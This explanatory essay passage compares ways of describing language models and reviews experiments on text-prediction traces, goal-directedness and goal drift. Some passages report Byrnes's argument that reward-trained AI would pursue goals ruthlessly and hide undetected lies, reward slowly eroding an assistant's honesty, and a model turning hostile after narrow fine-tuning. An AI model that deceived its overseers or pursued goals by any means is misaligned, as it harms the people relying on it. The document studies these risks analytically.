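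In another test, a user's message offers two tasks and says a coin flip will decide between them. One is a probability problem, a kind of task Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose, and the other is a request for help poisoning a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result of the flip, and the model has to continue it. The model wrote "heads", which led to the probability problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern generally held across 50 versions of the test, while the base model gave each side about 50%.

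A pure predictor of text should treat the coin as fair, so post-training changed more than the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, as a shoggoth might. It may have learned to write stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Or the Assistant's traits may have carried over into its portrayal of other people, which would fit the operating system view. They conclude that such observations provide little evidence for one view over another, and they are unsure how complete their own model is. They didn't find that the model became less useful during 2025, when companies substantially scaled up post-training, but they think it could in future.

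### When reward does most of the teaching

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that learning from reward will eventually replace imitation as the main source of AI abilities, and that the resulting systems will be much more dangerous. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argued that these systems would ruthlessly pursue their goals unless researchers make a conceptual breakthrough. He developed the argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

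Byrnes thinks that only two explanations work in practice for how an AI system finds the right actions to do something impressive. Either it imitates skilled people, or it is a consequentialist, meaning that it has preferences about the future and searches for actions that satisfy them. A system that imitates people will usually share their restraint, but one that searches for whatever gets the best score will use any means available unless something in its design prevents it. For example, if developers penalise such a system for lying, they discourage only the lies they detect.

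Byrnes doesn't think today's language models have crossed this line. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, also from 2026, he estimates that even if half of a model's training computation goes to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, that half might supply only 0.01% of the information it learns. An entire attempt at a problem may yield little more than a right-or-wrong verdict, while pre-training provides a correct answer for every token. He also argues that if reward had completely reshaped the models, their written reasoning would have drifted away from readable language, since the reward usually doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is readable.

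He doesn't deny that reinforcement learning makes models better at hard problems. In the earlier example of a problem with 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 10% of the time will practically never solve it. If training raises this to 95%, the model will solve it 36% of the time. It seems to have gained a new ability, although it could already get each step right some of the time.

People who responded to Byrnes questioned whether the amount of information matters much. Knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for takes up information but has no bearing on safety, while a small change could affect a model's goals. The coding experiments support this worry, since a few thousand examples were enough to make GPT-4o hostile. Readable reasoning isn't conclusive either, because a model could keep using ordinary words while the computations that choose them change a great deal.

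The larger disagreement is about whether imitation can take AI systems far beyond what people already know. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans invented science and industry over such periods, starting with no textbooks. He thinks current language models could not do the same, because something would have to select which new ideas to keep, and errors would build up unless it selected ideas based on whether they worked. That selection would eventually matter more than anything the models had learned from people.

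One reply is that people invent things, so a good enough imitation of people would also invent things, and would keep their restraint. Byrnes answers that language models are good at imitating a person who has studied category theory for a month, and a person who hasn't, but he doesn't think they can imitate the learning process well enough to learn a subject missing from their training text. If developers make up for this by adding a way to learn from results, he expects the models to become ruthless.

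Others expect reward to gradually distort the Assistant rather than preserve or replace it. A model that starts out portraying an honest assistant might learn, over many rewarded tasks, that convenient wording doesn't count as lying. It would still describe itself as honest and mostly behave like a helpful person. Asking what an honest, helpful character would do could then predict the model's behaviour correctly on ordinary requests but incorrectly where honesty reduces reward.

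## How well these descriptions predict behaviour

People describe a language model as a text predictor, a simulator of many characters, a single persona or a reward-seeker. On most requests, all four descriptions predict the same reply. If a user asks for the capital of France, a text predictor will write "Paris" because that word usually comes next, a helpful persona because it is the answer, and a reward-seeker because raters approve of correct answers. The reply "Paris" therefore does not favour any of them over the others. A description is useful if it predicts a result in advance of a test that a rival description does not.

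### What should be difficult for a text predictor

Researchers have put the text-predictor description through an unusually thorough test of this kind. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, borrowed their method from biology. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-token prediction.) Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds a year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on stored seeds. Someone who knew only what each bird has to do to survive could have guessed this. In the same way, McCoy and colleagues asked what a neural network should be good and bad at if its main task has been to predict the next word of internet text. They made three predictions:

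- Models will do better at tasks that are common in internet text than at rare tasks of equal complexity.
- Models will do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task has only one correct answer.
- Models will do better when the input is a probable piece of text, but this will matter less than the probability of the answer.

The prediction about common tasks follows from practice, because the network has seen more examples of them. The one about probable answers comes from Bayes' rule:

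P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

P(output) is the probability of the output text, whatever the input. When a model decodes a cipher, only one message fits a given code, so P(input | output) should be zero for every other message and P(output) should make no difference. But a network only approximates these probabilities and rarely makes one exactly zero, so P(output) can still affect its answer.

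Suppose a network puts P(input | output) at 0.9 for the correct message and at 0.01 for a wrong message that differs from it by a few letters. If the two messages are equally common as text, the correct one gets a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.01), or 99%. If the wrong one is 1,000 times as common, the correct one gets 0.9/(0.9 + 0.01 × 1,000), or 8%.

The probability of the input matters less than the probability of the answer, because its effect comes mainly from how much practice the network has had with that input. The word "time" has probably appeared in code more often than "emit" in a network's training data, so the network may encode "time" more reliably. The probability of the answer matters for the same reason, and also whenever the network is unsure which answer is correct.

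### Eleven simple tasks

McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks: swapping each article with the word before it, reversing a list of words, counting, forming acronyms, applying a linear function, multiplying, sorting, two kinds of cipher, Pig Latin, and recalling birthdays. They chose tasks that the models would sometimes get wrong, because results with no errors can't show which examples are harder. Most of these tasks have a simple procedure that works equally well for any input.

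A shift cipher, for example, moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and many explanations of ciphers do the same. GPT-4 decoded 76% of messages with a shift of 3 and 82% with a shift of 1, but only 2% with a shift of 2. The other comparisons had the same pattern:

| Task | Common version | GPT-4's accuracy | Rare version | GPT-4's accuracy |
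|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Encoding in Pig Latin | Endings in "-ay" | 39% | Endings in "-uv" | 13% |
| Forming an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Applying a linear function | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

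The common linear function converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Sorting numbers is a useful check because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on one order and 80% on the other.

GPT-4 did worse with a shift of 13 than with shifts of 1 and 3, even though 13 is by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched. It is common because people use it in online forums to hide spoilers. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents from the text they searched.

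To vary the probability of the answer, they made three sets of sentences. The high-probability set had 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the medium set, they had another language model replace some of the words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length, so this sentence became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the low-probability set, they shuffled all the words of the medium sentences except the first and last.

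GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages in a shift cipher (with a shift of 13) when the answer was a high-probability sentence, and 13% when it was a low-probability one. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words fell from 97% when the answer was high-probability to 53% when it was low-probability. The probability of the input had a smaller effect, as predicted. GPT-4 encoded 21% of the probable sentences correctly and 11% of the improbable ones, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

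The wrong answers also suggest that GPT-4 is predicting likely text. Given a message with a shift of 12 that meant "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A person who had trouble with the cipher would probably get a few letters wrong rather than write a different sentence in good English. A predictor that has learned the patterns of English could easily produce such a sentence when it is uncertain of the message.

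Almost any learner does better at what it has practised, so the results for rare tasks are evidence about the training data more than the objective. They do count against expecting GPT-4 to behave like a person, since a person who can decode shifts of 1 and 3 can also decode a shift of 2. The results for improbable answers are more specific to prediction, so they favour the text-predictor description more strongly. When GPT-4 counted letters, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, a number that people write less often. People may also make more slips with scrambled sentences, but it is hard to see why they would count 30 letters much better than 29.

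McCoy and colleagues predict that one version of a task should be harder than another when researchers test both in the same way, not that language models are incapable of any of these tasks. They mostly used plain prompts, and they acknowledge that asking for step-by-step reasoning can raise accuracy a lot. They left post-training out of their analysis, arguing that pre-training is much longer and probably shapes a model more.

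### Models trained to reason

Those scores are now out of date, and developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. If a lack of reasoning were the only cause of the embers, this training should have removed them.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems step by step. o1 did far better on the rare tasks. It scored 99.9% on acronyms made from second letters, where GPT-4 had scored 3%, and 100% on acronyms made from first letters.

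With scores this high, the tests could no longer show whether rare tasks were harder, so the researchers made two of the tests more difficult. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted them more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It decoded shift ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answers were very probable sentences, but did worse with the rarer shift of 12 when the answers were less probable. It also wrote far more hidden reasoning when forming acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, although it got nearly all of both right.

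The probability of the answer still had a clear effect. On the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable. McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1 may be biased towards probable text while it writes its reasoning, or towards lines of reasoning that lead to probable answers.

Penalised reinforcement learning could improve a model this much and still leave the pattern in place. It adds the difference in reward between two answers, divided by β, to the starting model's preference between them. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward 1 higher than a tempting wrong one, and β is 0.2, so the reward adds 5 nats in favour of the correct answer. That outweighs a starting preference of ten to one for the wrong answer (2.3 nats) but not one of a thousand to one (6.9 nats). This is only an illustration, because OpenAI hasn't published the details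 of o1's training.

Evidence from 2025 also supports this but is more limited. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports a test in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was asked to encode a nonsense string with a shift of 3. R1 could produce the correct intermediate steps, but all five of its final answers were wrong. Four swapped two neighbouring letters and the fifth had one wrong letter. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including R1, often got names wrong when decrypting two of its ciphers. Names are harder to guess from context than most words, so a text predictor should have trouble with them, although *CipherBank* attributes the errors to weak symbolic reasoning.

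Developers have since released much more capable models, and testing them would take harder examples. Many can also write and run a short program that shifts the letters of any message equally well, which McCoy and colleagues had suggested as a possible workaround. A model's answers may then show no trace of text prediction, even if the network has changed little.

### Scoring a goal by what it predicts

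The embers experiments test a description of what a model learned to do, but descriptions of what it is trying to achieve need a different test. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a numerical measure on Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

Their method starts with a possible goal, written as a utility U for each outcome. The next step is to work out how an agent with that goal would behave. Real agents make mistakes, so the method considers every level of competence. In the simplest case, where the agent makes one choice, the probability of action a is

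P(a) = exp(k · U(a)) / Σ exp(k · U(a′))

where U(a) is the expected utility of the action and the sum covers all the available actions a′. If k is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as k grows it chooses the best action more reliably. The final step is to find the k that best predicts the observed behaviour. The score is the amount by which this prediction lowers the log loss, compared with guessing that the agent acts at random.

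Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, the best k gives an 80% predicted probability of going towards the cheese, and the log loss is 0.50 nats. Random guessing would have a log loss of 0.69 nats, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two actions.

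An agent can't score above zero for an outcome it has no influence over. It also scores lower for easy goals. In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as the goal and found that even an agent using the best possible strategy scored lower, because agents with other aims would often end up there too.

The score does not distinguish seeking something from avoiding it. Suppose the agent from the red-door maze must choose between a blue door and red furniture, and chooses the furniture 80% of the time. It scores 0.19 for seeking red things and also 0.19 for seeking doors, because a negative k, which describes an agent that avoids doors, predicts the same choices. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give avoidance a negative score instead. In the original mazes, where every door was red, even this change would not separate the two goals,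 because the score describes behaviour only in the situations where it was measured.

Applying the method to text is harder. If the outcomes are the system's own actions, any system without randomness, even a brick, gets the maximum score, because we can invent a utility that rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards its own output. A better measurement would use something the text affects, such as whether a program runs or a customer buys the product. Researchers would also need a way to test what happens in that setting when the behaviour changes.

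### Giving a model a goal

Instead of inferring a goal, researchers can give a model one, as Everitt and colleagues did. To separate effort from ability, they define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one of their tasks, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but every measurement is noisy. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model could reach 17.4 centimetres with full use of its measuring ability, but its towers average 16.6, its goal-directedness is 1.6/2.4, or about 0.67. (The last two heights are invented.)

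Everitt and colleagues estimated how well each model would do if it fully used its abilities. They asked it just to report the height of one block, then simulated towers built using equally accurate estimates. In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disturbances and irrelevant Wikipedia passages. The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025.

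Every model took fewer measurements when it needed block heights to build something than when measuring them was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. The models ranked similarly across tasks, and the ranking roughly matched their persistence in rebuilding a tower that kept falling down, so the score seems to measure something fairly stable.

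These results count against describing the models as single-mindedly pursuing whatever goal the prompt states, but they don't show that the models lack goals. As Everitt and colleagues note, developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, and a model that pursued brevity would seem to put little effort into measuring blocks. The researchers also tried reasoning models but couldn't evaluate them systematically, because these models often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. That error would make sense for a system that continues transcripts, since the reply comes next in the text.

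A model may also drift from its goal over time. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to follow patterns in the context as it got longer. An imitator would be expected to follow these patterns, because a long record of past behaviour is strong evidence of what comes next.

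In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a stated goal and patterns in the training text might lead to different actions. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, move through a grid towards a goal square. Much of its behaviour fitted the goal. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, and when a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

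The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress, as in many games. A direct test would replace the key with an object that has no such association. If the model ignored the new object, the conjecture would be much stronger.

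They also trained separate programs to read the model's internal map of the grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map. Many errors that look like a failure to pursue the goal may therefore come from an inaccurate map. However, changing the model's internal states didn't reliably change its moves, so it is not yet clear that the model uses this map to choose them.

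### Fitting a character after the fact

A more basic complaint about the simulator and persona descriptions is that almost any output fits some character, so they don't predict which output will occur. If a kind chatbot becomes cruel, it can be described as having switched from a kind character to a cruel one.

Errors that no person would make should be a good test of the persona selection model, but Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is often difficult to decide whether a behaviour supports it. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its private reasoning that the equation was true, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was true. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was portraying an Assistant who is knowledgeable but also answers "no" to simple questions, perhaps because they look like tricks. They compare such errors to a story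 in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know the boiling point. Neither explanation would count against the persona selection model, but it would count against the model if the text served some other purpose, such as sending a coded message.

The persona description makes so many allowances that odd errors can hardly refute it. The best remedy is to use it to assign probabilities to the possible outcomes before each test, then score them with log loss. Suppose a test has ten possible outcomes. A description that fits all of them equally well gives each a probability of 10% and always loses 2.3 nats. A bolder description gives one outcome 60% and divides the rest equally among the other nine. It loses 0.51 nats when that outcome occurs and 3.11 when it doesn't, so it does better on average if it is right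 in more than about 31% of such tests. This scoring penalises flexibility only if people write down the forecast before they see the result.

MacDermott and colleagues deal with the same problem for goals. They don't allow a goal to refer to the system's own actions, and mention that one could instead penalise complicated goals. A similar rule for characters would limit the explanation to types that are common in the training text, so a character invented to fit one odd result would count as a failure.

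The persona description leads to some predictions that could turn out wrong. For example, developers who want an assistant to keep its instructions secret could train it either to answer untruthfully when users ask about them or to say that it can't share them. Marks and colleagues predict that training it to answer untruthfully will make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. If training only taught narrow habits, the choice would not affect how it answers unrelated questions. Anyone who can fine-tune a model could test this.

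Berglund and others trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although this training had included no examples of it doing so. The result fits the idea that the model uses what it has read about a character to portray that character. It is hard to explain if fine-tuning only teaches a model to copy the form of its examples.

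### A job or a species

Some critics reject the text-predictor description altogether. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that it confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use his evolved brain to keep a vow of celibacy. A popular theory in neuroscience also holds that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. Alexander argues that if this doesn't make people "just" predictors, training on text doesn't make language models "just" predictors either.

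He supports this with research by Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The task is next-token prediction, but the network does it by representing its position in the line as a point on a curve in a six-dimensional space and comparing positions by rotating such curves, not by looking up how often a break follows the last word. Training on prediction produced this method, but nobody could have worked it out from the loss function.

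Alexander is right that a training objective doesn't describe a network's thoughts, and his argument answers well those who infer from the objective that a model can't reason. But it doesn't show that the objective is useless for predicting behaviour. People still carry traces of how they evolved. McCoy and colleagues mention back pain, which is common partly because the human spine developed from that of animals that walked on four legs, and a taste for fatty food, which was useful when such food was scarce. GPT-4's trouble with the number 29 is a similar trace of its training.

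### The same task, different algorithms

A description of the training task also leaves open how the network performs it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explains this using three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out, which in a language model are its artificial neurons and their connections. Birds face the same aerodynamic problem, for example, but some solve it by flapping and others by soaring.

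McCoy and colleagues made the predictions in "Embers of Autoregression" at the computational level, by applying Bayes' rule to the problem that a language model faces. They say explicitly that the network may not compute a prior and a likelihood, so the success of the predictions doesn't reveal the algorithm it uses. For example, two models can finish a couplet equally well when one plans the rhyme and the other improvises it.

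This matters most for deceptive alignment, since a description of the task fits a deceptive network as well as an ordinary predictor.

A description of the ideal solution remains useful even if the system only approximates it, because departures from the ideal show where to look for an algorithm. If GPT-4's judgements followed probability theory, the probabilities it gives to an event happening and not happening would add up to 1. Ku and colleagues report that such combinations of GPT-4's judgements deviate systematically from the rules, in much the same way as people's do. Finding this pattern required a standard to compare the judgements with. The pattern could come from imitating people's judgements or from similar limits on how GPT-4 and people estimate probabilities, and deciding between these explanations would take experiments at the algorithmic level.

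### Four descriptions compared

More than one of the four descriptions can apply to the same model. McCoy and colleagues conclude from o1 that a full account of a system has to include every kind of training it has had, since o1 improved with reinforcement learning but still showed some effects of text prediction. A practical approach is to choose the description that suits the model's training and the situation, and to test it on cases where the others predict different behaviour.

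"Text predictor" here means a system that produces probable text, not an agent that values accurate predictions. As janus pointed out, such an agent should also try to make its text easier to predict. "Reward-seeker" means a system that does whatever it expects to score well, regardless of the character the prompt describes.

| Description | A prediction peculiar to it | Where it holds | Where it fails |
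|---|---|---|---|
| Text predictor | A task with one correct answer gets harder when that answer is improbable text | Base models, and to a lesser degree GPT-4 and o1 | Tasks that a model performs almost perfectly or hands to a program; Claude Sonnet 4.5's coin flips, which favoured the task it preferred |
| Simulator of characters | The same network shows different aims and levels of skill when the prompt implies a different author | Base models, such as Codex when it continued buggy code | Assistants that keep one character across most prompts |
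| Single persona | Training on one narrow behaviour changes unrelated answers to suit the sort of person who would behave that way | Chat assistants, such as GPT-4o after training on insecure code | Base models; text outside the chat layout; contradictions that no plausible character would write |
| Reward-seeker | When the scoring rule and the user's request conflict, the model follows the scoring rule in every role | At most, models with heavy reinforcement learning, on tasks like those that earned reward | Base models, which have never had a reward; sabotage that earned nothing and became rarer when the training prompt allowed cheating |
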